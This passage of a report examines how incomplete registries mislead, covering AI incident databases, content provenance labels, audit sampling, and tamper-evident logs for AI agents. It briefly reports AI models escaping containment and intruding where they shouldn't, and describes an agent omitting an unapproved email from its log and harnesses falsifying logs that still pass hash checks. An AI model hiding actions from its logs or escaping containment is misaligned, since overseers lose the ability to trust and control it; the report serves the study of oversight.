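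The estimate might still be too low. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face. If outsiders tell a company about incidents, their tip-offs put those incidents on both lists and make the company's own monitoring look better than it is. An incident that left no public trace and that nobody inside the company noticed could not be on either list, and comparing the lists would not recover it.

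### When the number of reports rises

The number of reports is the amount of AI use, multiplied by the average number of harmful incidents per use and the share of those incidents that are reported. A change in any of the three can change the number of reports from one year to the next.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 4 million |
| Harmful events per million uses | 100 | 50 |
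| Harmful events | 100 | 200 |
| Share that gets into the record | 5% | 20% |
| Reports | 5 | 40 |

In this invented example, reports rise eightfold, although harm only doubles and each use becomes half as dangerous. Someone who saw only the last row could not tell this apart from a technology that had become eight times as dangerous. Reports can also fall while harm grows, because journalists may stop writing about a type of failure once it is familiar.

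Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals, because a constant bias cancels out. If a database always records 5% of events, twice as many reports means twice as many events. This works only if the recorded share stays the same, and it often doesn't, as the end of Medtronic's reporting exemption showed.

In one worked example, on chatbots that encourage or fail to discourage suicide or self-harm in the United States, the measured increase depends heavily on what counts as one event. An AI model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimated how many cases each one described. It found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were about individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. The number of entries therefore grew sixfold,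 while the number about individuals tripled. Estimated cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, at least a 5,000-fold increase, and nearly all of that must come from a few entries that each cover many people. None of these three increases measures how much more often chatbots responded in this way.

Dividing incidents by use removes one of the three causes. Abraham and colleagues could do this for self-driving cars in California because companies there must report mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the news database was flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They conclude that more driving, not greater danger, explains the number of incidents. Mileage certainly matters, but the fall in the rate could be chance. If the true rate had not changed, a trend at least that strong would appear about 27% of the time. Most other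 AI products have no public record of use.

People are so eager to find trends that they see them in weak data. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post on the AI Incident Database's site that called deepfake-enabled fraud "now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" as finding such fraud on an industrial scale. The claim may be true, but the study was an informal post about entries taken largely from the press, which then reported the post as new evidence.

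A chart of reported incidents at AI companies would rise steeply in the second half of 2026. More incidents probably did occur, since models became more capable and companies gave them more to do, but some of the rise must come from OpenAI's new reporting rules, Anthropic's review and the outsiders who started looking. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that this did not mean it had never happened at Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and others. By November, according to NPR, Meta had also said that its AI systems had broken into places they shouldn't have.

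## What relying on an incomplete record does

An incomplete registry catches some problems that people would otherwise miss, but it can still leave them worse off than having no registry if an empty search makes them skip other checks that would have worked. Labels on AI-made content are a good way to study this effect because experimenters can label some items, leave others unlabeled and measure what readers believe.

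### How a picture gets a record of its origin, and loses it

Most signed origin records follow C2PA, an open standard named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, describe how it works. In outline:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a "manifest", which describes how it made or changed the file.
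2. It attaches the manifest to the file and adds a digital signature, which breaks if anyone later alters the record.
3. A platform's or viewer's software checks the signature and shows who signed.

A valid signature shows that the record is intact, but not that the picture is truthful. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

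The manifest is easy to lose because it is stored beside the picture in the file. A screenshot copies only the picture, and a platform may drop the manifest when it converts an upload to another format. A watermark lasts longer because it is in the picture itself. An encoder makes changes too small to see, and a decoder can often still find them after someone has edited the file. The watermark may hold only a reference number, but software can use that number to look up the full manifest. Skilled attackers can remove watermarks too, and Young and colleagues cite methods that do so almost perfectly with little damage to the image.

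Many files never had a record. Older cameras and some AI tools don't write one, and plain text has nowhere to put one. If a picture has no record, its origin is unknown, but people can misread the absence in two opposite ways. Someone who expects AI pictures to carry a record will take the picture for a photograph, while someone who expects genuine photographs to carry one will take it for a fake. The second mistake hurts a witness whose old phone doesn't write records, and Young and colleagues want the industry to work on preventing it.

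They also recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals, such as a watermark that leads to no valid manifest, to forensic investigators. This is sensible, since a forger can add a watermark to a real photograph. But a blank result could then also mean that the tool found something and didn't show it.

### How much AI content platforms label

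In 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried a signed record, and posted it on eight platforms. None of them kept the record, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video was AI-made. A test with one video can show whether a platform has put the standard into practice, though it isn't enough to estimate a rate.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that autumn. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33%. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports these results:

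| Platform | Share of AI items labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Labelling rates depend on the tools as well as the platforms. Meta did not seem to be adding signed records to images from its own meta.ai site, although it sits on the C2PA's steering committee. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the test that came from OpenAI's models, so a tester who used only OpenAI's tools would have given those three platforms perfect scores.

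How much a user can infer from a missing label depends on the share of AI-made pictures that the platform labels. Suppose 20% of the pictures in a feed are AI-made. If the platform labels 67% of those, an unlabelled picture has about an 8% chance of being AI-made. If it labels only 14%, the chance is about 18%, hardly lower than the 20% for a picture chosen at random.

Even these figures probably understate how often deceptive content goes unlabelled. The audited tools came from large companies that have promised to mark their output, and the tester had no reason to evade the labels. Anyone who wants to pass off a fake can choose a tool that adds no marks, so the omission is selective.

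### The European marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new AI systems to mark the images, audio, video and text those systems generate so that software can detect them. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. All the audits above were done before both dates, so labelling rates may have improved since.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a provider can comply with the EU AI Act's transparency rules. Providers who sign the code must generally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough. Ordinary text needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. The code is voluntary, though the European Commission has assessed it as adequate. A provider that breaks the Act's rules risks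 a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

Some AI content can still lawfully go unmarked. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, explains that the marking duty doesn't apply to pictures generated before 2 August 2026. The duty also exempts grammar correction, translation and some output that stays inside closed business systems. An unmarked picture seen in 2030 may be an AI image from 2025.

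Marking a file is also different from showing viewers a label. The Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to label it visibly, but it doesn't directly require platforms to display a label when they detect a provider's hidden mark. California's law goes further, according to a January 2026 account by Young and colleagues. From January 2027, large platforms there must look for standard provenance data, show users what it reveals about AI generation, and keep it where technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders must offer buyers the option of adding such data. The law also requires AI providers' marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, but Young and colleagues think no current method meets that standard.

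If these laws work, a missing label will become better evidence that a picture is genuine. Users may also trust unlabeled pictures more, including the fakes that were never labeled.

### What labels do to the items without them

Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made unlabelled ones more believable, which they called the "implied truth effect". In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of headlines. Those who saw warnings on some of the false headlines believed the labelled ones less, but the unlabelled false ones slightly more, than people who saw no warnings.

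In a second experiment, 1,568 people chose which headlines they would consider sharing. The table gives the share of false headlines they chose.

| Labels shown | False headlines with a label | False headlines without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "False" on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Also "true" on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Part of this effect is reasonable. If fact-checkers have labelled some of the false headlines, the unlabelled ones are more likely to be true, as Pennycook and colleagues showed with a formal model. But a reader who is right to trust unlabelled headlines more can still be misled more often by the false ones that fact-checkers haven't reached.

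AI labels are a harder case because they cover only how a picture was made, not whether the accompanying claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers distinguish the two. They showed 24 social media posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and half of each kind had AI-made pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI picture, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. Everyone said whether they believed each claim.

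Labels helped a little where they appeared. Readers correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But readers who saw labels in the feed became worse at rejecting false claims with ordinary photographs. The statistical model that Höltervennhoff and colleagues fitted implies that accuracy on these posts fell from roughly 72% to 69%. They found no significant difference on these posts between the group with correct labels and the group with faulty ones.

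The harm can occur even when the labelling is complete. An ordinary photograph has no AI label because it isn't AI-made, but readers wrongly treated the absence of a label as a sign that the claim was true. A bank makes the same mistake if it assumes a customer is honest because they aren't on a sanctions list.

The gain and the loss are about the same size, so AI labels would reduce belief in false posts overall only if about half or more of those posts used labeled AI pictures. The labels also made readers less willing to believe true claims with AI pictures. Overall, readers became very slightly worse at telling true from false (an effect size of 0.05, where 0.2 is conventionally small), and the result was barely statistically significant.

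Other experiments suggest that people often pay AI labels little attention:

- Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels on news headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that the labels lowered trust in the headlines that carried them but did not affect the others. They suspect that pictures and text work differently.
- *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. The message was about equally persuasive whether participants were told that an AI or a human expert had written it, or were told nothing.
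- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults, which is more representative than the usual volunteers. Labelling an article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

Only Altay and Gilardi's null result bears directly on unlabelled items, since the other two experiments didn't show labelled and unlabelled items side by side. Showing them together seems to matter. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Telling readers that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. People seem to use a label to sort items into groups, and when they do, the unlabelled items benefit from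 not having one.

The implied truth effect is therefore fairly well established for warnings that something is false. For AI labels, the evidence is one small positive result with pictures and a null result with headlines.

### A gun sale in Texas

Relying on an incomplete record can do much more damage than believing a false post usually does. On 5 November 2017, Devin Kelley shot and killed 26 people, by the official count, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. An Air Force court-martial had convicted him in 2012 of assaulting his wife and stepson, and the conviction barred him from buying guns. The Air Force never sent his fingerprints or the conviction to the FBI. Licensed dealers ran the required background checks, found no reason to refuse him, and sold him the guns.

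The Defense Department's inspector general published a wider check a month later. Of 2,502 service members convicted in 2015 and 2016 whose records should have gone to the FBI, the armed forces had failed to send fingerprints for 601 (24%) and the outcome of the case for 780 (31%). In a later report on Kelley, the inspector general found that the Air Force had missed four opportunities to send his fingerprints and two to send the outcome of his case.

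Survivors and victims' families sued the government. In July 2021 a federal judge found it 60% responsible for the shooting and Kelley 40%. The judge concluded that the Air Force would more likely than not have deterred Kelley from the attack if it had reported his conviction. The government had argued that he could have found a gun some other way. It settled in 2023 for $144.5 million.

The case is much stronger evidence of harm from a missing entry than the accounts of hospital purchases and surgical staplers, because investigators traced particular sales to a particular unfiled record. The Air Force's failure made the background-check system worse than a complete one, but the case doesn't show that the system was worse than having none. Without it, a dealer would have had little more than the buyer's own written answers about past convictions, and Kelley had a strong reason to lie.

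### When a registry does more harm than good

For an incomplete registry to be worse than none, three things have to be true:

1. Without the registry, people would catch a worthwhile share of problems. Call this share i.
2. With the registry, they check unlisted things less carefully and catch only a smaller share, j.
3. The registry's coverage, c, is too low to make up the difference.

If people stop every problem on the list, the total share they catch with the registry is c + (1 − c)j. The registry does harm when this is less than i, which means when

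c < (i − j) / (1 − j).

Suppose a buyer's own tests would catch half of all faulty products, but the buyer relies on a registry and gives unlisted products only a quick check, which catches 10% of the faulty ones. The registry then does harm if it lists less than about 44% of faulty products. If it lists 30%, the buyer catches 37% of all faulty products instead of 50%.

The next table gives the coverage a registry needs to avoid doing harm.

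| Caught without a registry (i) | People halve their success on unlisted things | They lose four-fifths of it | They stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 88% | 90% |

An incomplete registry is most dangerous where people already had a good way to find the problem. Surgeons could learn about device failures by asking colleagues. More than two-thirds of those in Kwazneski's survey knew of a stapler malfunction, so asking any two of them would have turned one up about nine times in ten. A surgeon who searched the device database instead of asking could easily have ended up less well informed. Gun dealers, by contrast, had almost no independent way to discover a conviction, so even a very incomplete file was an improvement.

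Whether relying on an incomplete record displaces better evidence varies across AI oversight. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can test it on its own patients' records, and would lose that evidence if it relied on an incident registry instead. A regulator has few other ways to learn about a training run inside a company, so an incomplete record of reported runs is unlikely to displace a better source.

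The argument depends mainly on people relaxing their other checks, and the experiments found much less relaxation than the 44% example assumes. In the example, the buyer's success rate falls by 80% in relative terms. If declining to share a false headline counts as catching it, Pennycook and colleagues' participants caught 70.2% without labels and 63.8% of the unlabelled ones when labels were present, a relative drop of about 9%. With AI labels, readers' success in rejecting false claims with ordinary photographs had a relative drop of about 5%.

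People in the experiments would still have shared 16.1% of the headlines labelled "false", which also makes a partial list less useful than the formula assumes. At that rate, labels would reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if fact-checkers covered more than about 32% of them. If nobody had shared the labelled headlines, 18% would have been enough. Both figures assume that unlabelled headlines get the same boost however many others have labels. When few headlines are labelled, sensible readers should find a missing label only slightly reassuring, so the real break-even points are probably lower.

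Professional users might cut back their own checks far more than these readers did. A person scrolling through posts spends only a few seconds on each and has little checking to cut, whereas a company can cancel a whole inspection. Some organisations update a program only when a scanner reports a flaw, and AI models used as checkers often treat partial lists as complete. Employees who can show they made the required search may also feel safe from blame. But people who rely on a list might not have done anything better without it. Measuring whether they would have requires an experiment in which some inspectors or buyers have an incomplete registry, others have none, and both groups face the same faults.

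Relying on an incomplete list can help banks catch more fraudulent companies while missing more of the damage. In the earlier example of careless and determined fraudsters, the list covered 78% of the fraudulent companies, but those companies accounted for only 34% of the damage. Suppose banks would catch half the fraudulent companies without the list, but with it would catch all the listed ones and 10% of the unlisted ones. Using the list would then raise the share of companies caught from 50% to 80%, but lower the share of damage those companies account for from 50% to 41%.

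That result assumes that ordinary checks work as well on determined fraudsters as on careless ones, which is doubtful. If banks without the list caught only a fifth of the determined companies, they would prevent about 29% of the damage, and the list would be an improvement again. So the argument is strongest for problems that are missing from the registry but easy to find by looking directly.

The formula also leaves out the time that checking takes. A bank that spends less time on unlisted customers may use it to investigate listed ones or to check more customers. That could justify missing a few cases, as long as somebody has estimated how many are likely to be missed.

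### Telling users about the gaps

Telling users that the registry is incomplete prevents it from doing harm, whatever its coverage, if they then check unlisted things as carefully as they would have without it. Some users do adjust, as many security professionals did when the US vulnerability database fell behind.

The evidence on ordinary readers is less reassuring. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, earlier research found that the implied truth effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, 67.3% of the people who saw only correct labels thought that some AI pictures had gone unlabelled. The wording of the question may have encouraged that answer, but the result suggests that people rely on labels even when they suspect gaps.

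A mark on each item seems to work better than a general notice. When Pennycook and colleagues also put "true" labels on some of the true headlines, people became slightly less willing to share unlabelled false headlines than people who saw no labels. An unlabelled headline no longer looked as if it might have passed a check, because headlines that had passed one were labelled. YouTube similarly displays a "captured with a camera" notice on a video when a signed record supports it. If platforms used such notices alongside AI labels, users would have more reason to treat an unlabelled video as one of unknown origin.

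*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues for concentrating on positive marks, since signed records can raise confidence in verified material even though they can't label everything else. It would give priority to official announcements, election information and evidence for courts. This is a good use of an incomplete system. An election office can sign every announcement it makes, and voters who know this can reasonably distrust an unsigned one. Applying the same rule to bystanders' videos would be a mistake, since most bystanders have no signing camera.

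### Partial lists that inform, deter and improve

Entries can also make people more careful about things that aren't listed. A surgeon who reads 84 reports of misfiring staplers may test the next one before using it, whatever its make. In that case j is higher than i, and the registry helps at any coverage. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether seeing AI labels would similarly make readers think harder about every post, and found the reverse. Incident reports may do better because they describe how something failed, while an AI label only names a category.

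Another possible benefit is deterrence, since a supplier might well test a product more carefully if a public registry could list its failures. In the example with 30% coverage, 63 of every 100 problems get past the buyer, compared with 50 without a registry. The two numbers would be equal if the registry prevented just over a fifth of the problems from arising. Nobody seems to have measured deterrence for AI registries, and suppliers who expect to stay off the list have little reason to change.

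Registries can also improve. Between Indicator's two audits, about five months apart, every platform except Instagram increased the share of AI content it labelled. After the Texas shooting, Congress passed a law in 2018 that requires federal agencies to certify twice a year whether they are submitting records to the background-check system. Neither improvement came from ordinary use. A journalist went looking for missing labels, and the missing conviction was discovered because of the shooting. Dealers who had run thousands of routine checks could not tell that records were missing.

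## Ways to test and enforce completeness

Routine searches rarely expose missing records, so someone has to look for gaps deliberately or ensure that omitting an entry causes problems for whoever left it out. The easiest and weakest remedy is to document what the registry covers. The strictest is to use software that blocks any action it can't first record.

### Coverage statements

A coverage statement lets users work out what an empty search means. For an AI incident registry, a good one would give:

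- the definition of an incident, and the systems and places in scope;
- the period for which the operator believes the registry is complete, and the date of the last update;
- the exempt categories, and the number of entries withheld or awaiting review;
- who files the entries;
- the fields that every entry has filled in, so that users know what they can search by;
- the date and result of the last test for missing entries.

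After an empty search, users answer "no" only if the registry's completeness statement covers the whole question, and "unknown" otherwise. Suppose a registry is complete for incidents that developers reported to California between January and September 2026, and a certain model isn't in it. Users can answer "no" when asked whether the developer reported an incident with that model in June. Whether it reported one in October is unknown, and so is whether the model has ever harmed anyone.

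In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) writes a similar rule into the specifications of companies' AI agents. The agent marks the result of each lookup as a value, an empty match, an error or out of date. If it can't reach the monitoring data, it must not report that there is no outage. It must name the missing evidence and either withhold its conclusion or pass the question to a person. Whether an empty match counts as a "no" depends on the source's coverage.

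In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives auditors three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. An auditor who chooses "undecidable" must name the missing record, so the reader at least learns what to ask for.

Neither Song nor Zhao tested these rules on a real registry. The drug label experiment by Min and colleagues suggests that a written notice isn't enough, since small AI models often overlooked it. It would be safer for the registry's search software to apply the rule and display "unknown" instead of an empty page.

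Requiring the statement wouldn't make it useful. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 versions of three invented decision records, giving each version one defect. Format-checking software rejected every version with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were empty.

Every AI registry could publish a coverage statement with little effort, but users will get many more "unknown" answers and may learn to ignore them. The statement is also an unverified claim by the operator. The IRS could have called its AI inventory complete in good faith, because the officials responsible for one contract didn't know that the contractor was using AI.

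### Testing from the world to the list

Checking a random sample of a registry's entries cannot reveal omissions, because missing entries have no chance of being sampled. Suppose two registries cover the same 1,000 incidents, but one lists all of them and the other lists only 600. An inspector who checks 50 entries from each will find 50 genuine incidents both times. Even checking all 600 entries in the shorter registry would not reveal the missing 400.

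Financial auditors face this problem when they look for unrecorded debts. A company that wants to look healthier can leave an unpaid bill out of its year-end accounts. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of American listed companies, auditors should draw the sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For debts, they can sample payments the company made after the year ended. If a payment in January was for goods that arrived in December, the debt should have been in the accounts. The test works because suppliers want to be paid, so most hidden debts eventually lead to a payment. To find unrecorded sales, auditors can start from shipping documents.

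The same method could work for AI registries:

| Registry | Pick a sample of | Then look for |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI inventory | Software contracts and invoices | An entry for each AI product |
| Reported computing power | Large cloud or electricity bills | The training runs that used the power |
| Incident registry | Emergency fixes and sudden shutdowns of a model | A report of what went wrong |

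A random sample of AI products from the invoices gives an estimate of the inventory's coverage. If 40 of 50 sampled products are in the inventory, coverage is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. An inspector who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95% needs to check 59 products and find all of them in the inventory, because the chance of that happening at 95% coverage is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 0.05. Checking 59 products is a modest amount of work for a government auditor with access to the invoices.

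The estimate applies only to things that leave a trace in the source. A free chatbot leaves no invoice, and Dutch auditors who asked public bodies to list their systems could not count any the bodies had forgotten. A simple random sample can also miss a few very serious omissions. The PCAOB lets auditors examine the most important items one by one, divide the rest into similar groups, and sample each group. An AI regulator could likewise check every emergency shutdown at the leading developers and only a sample of those elsewhere.

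Inspectors can also plant known cases, as Indicator did when it posted AI pictures to see which ones platforms labelled. For an incident registry, a tester could file 20 realistic reports through the usual channels and see how many appeared in the public database, how soon, and under what names. A test report filed under the FDA's old exemption would never have reached MAUDE. The operator would need to remove the test reports afterwards so they didn't inflate the counts.

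Planted reports test only what happens after somebody files. To test whether a developer files at all, an outside evaluator could privately tell the developer about a real, reportable fault and then check whether the registry received a report before the deadline.

### Reports from a second party

A regulator can find omissions without an inspection if somebody else has to report the same thing. Tax offices rely heavily on this. American employers report each worker's pay to the IRS, whose computers compare it with the worker's own tax return. The employer has little reason to help hide the wages, because it deducts them from its taxable profit.

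The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives these rates of misreporting:

| Who else reports the income | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|
| Others report most of it and withhold tax, as with wages | 1% |
| Others report most of it but don't withhold tax | 6% |
| Others report little or none, as with many sole traders | 55% |

The rates, which are still the latest, come from tax years 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumed that behaviour had not changed since. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that an update due in autumn 2025 is late. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* still described the 2022 projections as the most recent.

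Second-party reporting doesn't explain all of the difference between 1% and 55%. Sole traders often take cash and calculate their own expenses, which gives them more ways to misreport. The more relevant comparison for an AI regulator is also between 55% and 6%, not 1%, because incident reporting has no equivalent of withholding tax. But the gap is so large that second-party reports would probably help even if they had only a fraction of this effect.

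Several groups could play the employer's part for AI:

| Second party | What it could report | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Customers renting enough chips for a large training run | Developers that use their own data centres |
| Chip sellers | Who bought how many chips | Resold chips, and what buyers use them for |
| Business customers | Incidents that affected them | Faults that stay inside the developer |
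| Outside evaluators | Dangerous behaviour in tests | Models the developer doesn't show them |
| Employees | Incidents and training runs inside the company | Events nobody noticed |

Reports from outside organizations would be useful only if those organizations had no strong reason to protect the developer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, but they also own stakes in leading AI developers. An evaluator may depend on the developer for its next contract, and a hospital may keep quiet about an incident that could get it sued. Rules would have to make these reports compulsory and stop developers from forbidding them by contract.

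Employees know the most about what a registry omits, but they also risk the most by reporting it. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at large developers from retaliation if they report serious dangers. Such protection costs the state little and could help reveal unregistered incidents and internal models, which the other groups see least.

### Certificate Transparency

A stricter approach is to make an unlisted thing useless. The best working example comes from website security.

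When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document that vouches for its identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created a false certificate for Google's sites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no way to see every certificate that authorities had issued in its name. Its engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which works roughly as follows:

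1. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually a day.
3. The website presents the certificate together with the timestamps.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if it lacks enough valid timestamps.
5. Programs called monitors read the logs and alert a site's owner to certificates the owner didn't request.

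The log can prove that it contains a given certificate. It computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. Anyone can use about 30 of the intermediate fingerprints to check that a given certificate, in a log of a billion, contributed to the final fingerprint. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older version.

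These proofs don't cover certificates that nobody submitted. Some browsers refuse unlogged certificates, so an attacker can't use one against people with those browsers. Chrome and Safari have both done this since 2018. Shaw (2026) points out in *No Decision Without a Record* that the check relies on the log's promise to record the certificate, and that auditors discover a broken promise only later.

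The monitors catch certificates that are in the log but shouldn't exist. In September 2015 Google noticed a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by an authority owned by Symantec. Symantec's first review found 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google then found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164, plus 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered, so its first review had found less than 1% of the eventual total.

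Certificate Transparency works because the browser receives every certificate a site presents to its users, and can automatically check each one in a fraction of a second and reject any that aren't logged. An attacker can still use an unlogged certificate against programs that don't check.

### Banning unregistered AI models

No gatekeeper sees every use of an AI model. A cloud provider could refuse to host a large model without proof of registration, and an app store could refuse to sell it. But neither would know about a model that a developer uses only on its own computers.

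Hadfield and colleagues propose the broadest ban, which would apply to developers, companies, individuals and governments. But customers couldn't look a model up, because the register would be confidential. The government could instead give each registered model a signed certificate that software can check, without publishing how the developer trained the model.

McKernon and colleagues propose having business customers check that a model is registered. This is easier to enforce because businesses keep contracts and invoices that an inspector can examine. It doesn't cover private users, or a developer's internal use of a model it never sells.

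The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule that is already law, though it does not yet apply. As passed in 2024, the Act forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system if they find that it isn't in the EU database. A public buyer is a reasonable gatekeeper because it has to approve the purchase anyway. But the rule works only if someone has correctly rated the system as high-risk and the buyer knows that the product contains AI.

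None of these bans would work for incidents, because companies don't seek approval for them in advance. A government could instead attach the penalty to something the company wants later. An insurer, for example, could refuse to pay for an incident that the company hadn't reported, much as Britain stops foreign companies from selling property until they register. This would do little to get incidents reported when they lead to no claim, as with most near misses.

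### Logs of AI agents' actions

An AI agent's log is a small registry of what the agent did. It usually comes from the harness, the software that runs the agent and passes its requests to other programs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. If somebody changes an entry in the middle, the fingerprints no longer match. *Auditable Agents (2026)* ranks logs by how well they are protected, from unprotected logs, through append-only logs and hash chains, to signed logs. Even a log at the top of that scale can be incomplete. If its newest entries are deleted, the remaining chain is shorter but still valid, and an action that the harness never recorded leaves no break in the chain.

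Zhao proves this by comparing two hypothetical months at a company that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. In the first month, the agent sends two approved emails. In the second, it sends the same two and an unapproved third, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs and their signatures are identical, so anyone who has only the log must reach the same verdict for both months and can't use it to confirm the company's claim.

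An auditor could use the company's mail server records to check the claim that every email the agent sent was approved, if all outgoing email has to pass through the server and the agent's team can't alter its records. One unapproved email in those records would disprove the claim, provided the log of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim takes more work, because the auditor has to match every email the agent sent with an approval. Zhao therefore recommends that companies name a second writer to record each important type of action. The proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and independent, which may be optimistic if both teams report to the same manager.

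Dai and colleagues tested how much a second record helps. They first made a harness falsify its log as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. Its hash chain verified all 28 times. They also removed, changed or added one item in copies of other logs and asked readers which logs had been altered:

| Who checked the logs | Altered logs detected | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
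|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Panels of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Automatic comparison with an outside record | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The last row comes from a different set of runs, but the gap is too large for that to explain. The testing environment kept the outside record, a separate copy of the messages between the harness and the AI model. The model's supplier had also stored every call, and its copy matched the outside record exactly. Model suppliers could therefore act as the second writer for many agents, though they would see only what passed through the model.

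The outside record also exposed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected them and saved neither the model's message nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. The tasks were short programming jobs, so the rates may be quite different for agents that handle payments or medical records.

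*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an agent uses write the second record. For example, a bank that receives a payment request from an agent would sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge the receipt. But a service could fail to publish a receipt or collude with the company, and an action that involves no outside service would produce no receipt. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to take part. A large customer or a regulator would probably have to require them to.

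### Refusing actions that can't be recorded

A second record reveals a missing entry after the event, while a fail-closed system prevents one by saving the record before the action can go ahead. Shaw measured how well this works in Oathpost, a program that decides whether an agent may carry out each action. Oathpost writes its decision to a database and answers the agent only after receiving confirmation that the record is on disk. If it can't save the record, it gives no decision.

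Shaw ran the system 70 times and, in 65 of them, caused one of 13 kinds of fault, such as crashing the database or filling the disk. A separate program then compared every answer the agents had received with the log.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests | 155,946 |
| Decisions returned | 125,112 |
| Requests refused | 29,166 |
| Requests with no answer | 1,668 |
| Decisions returned without a record | 0 |

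To check that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw also tested a weaker setting, in which the database confirmed each record before it was safely on disk. Crashing the database then lost seven decisions over five runs, but the hash chain still passed verification every time.

At low load, saving the record took 13 of the 29 milliseconds the server spent on each decision, or about 45%. One customer's agents could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second while 99% of answers arrived within half a second. A company whose agents took 1,000 actions a second would need to spread the records over at least 18 separate chains and use more powerful equipment than the single laptop Shaw used.

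Little of this slowdown came from waiting for the disk, since the weaker setting handled almost the same number of decisions, 59.6 a second. The system was limited mainly by adding entries to each chain one at a time, with several messages to the database for each. Safe storage may slow other designs much more. Shaw cites a prototype by Beshane that handled about 27,000 requests a second when it saved records in batches and 242 when it saved each one separately.

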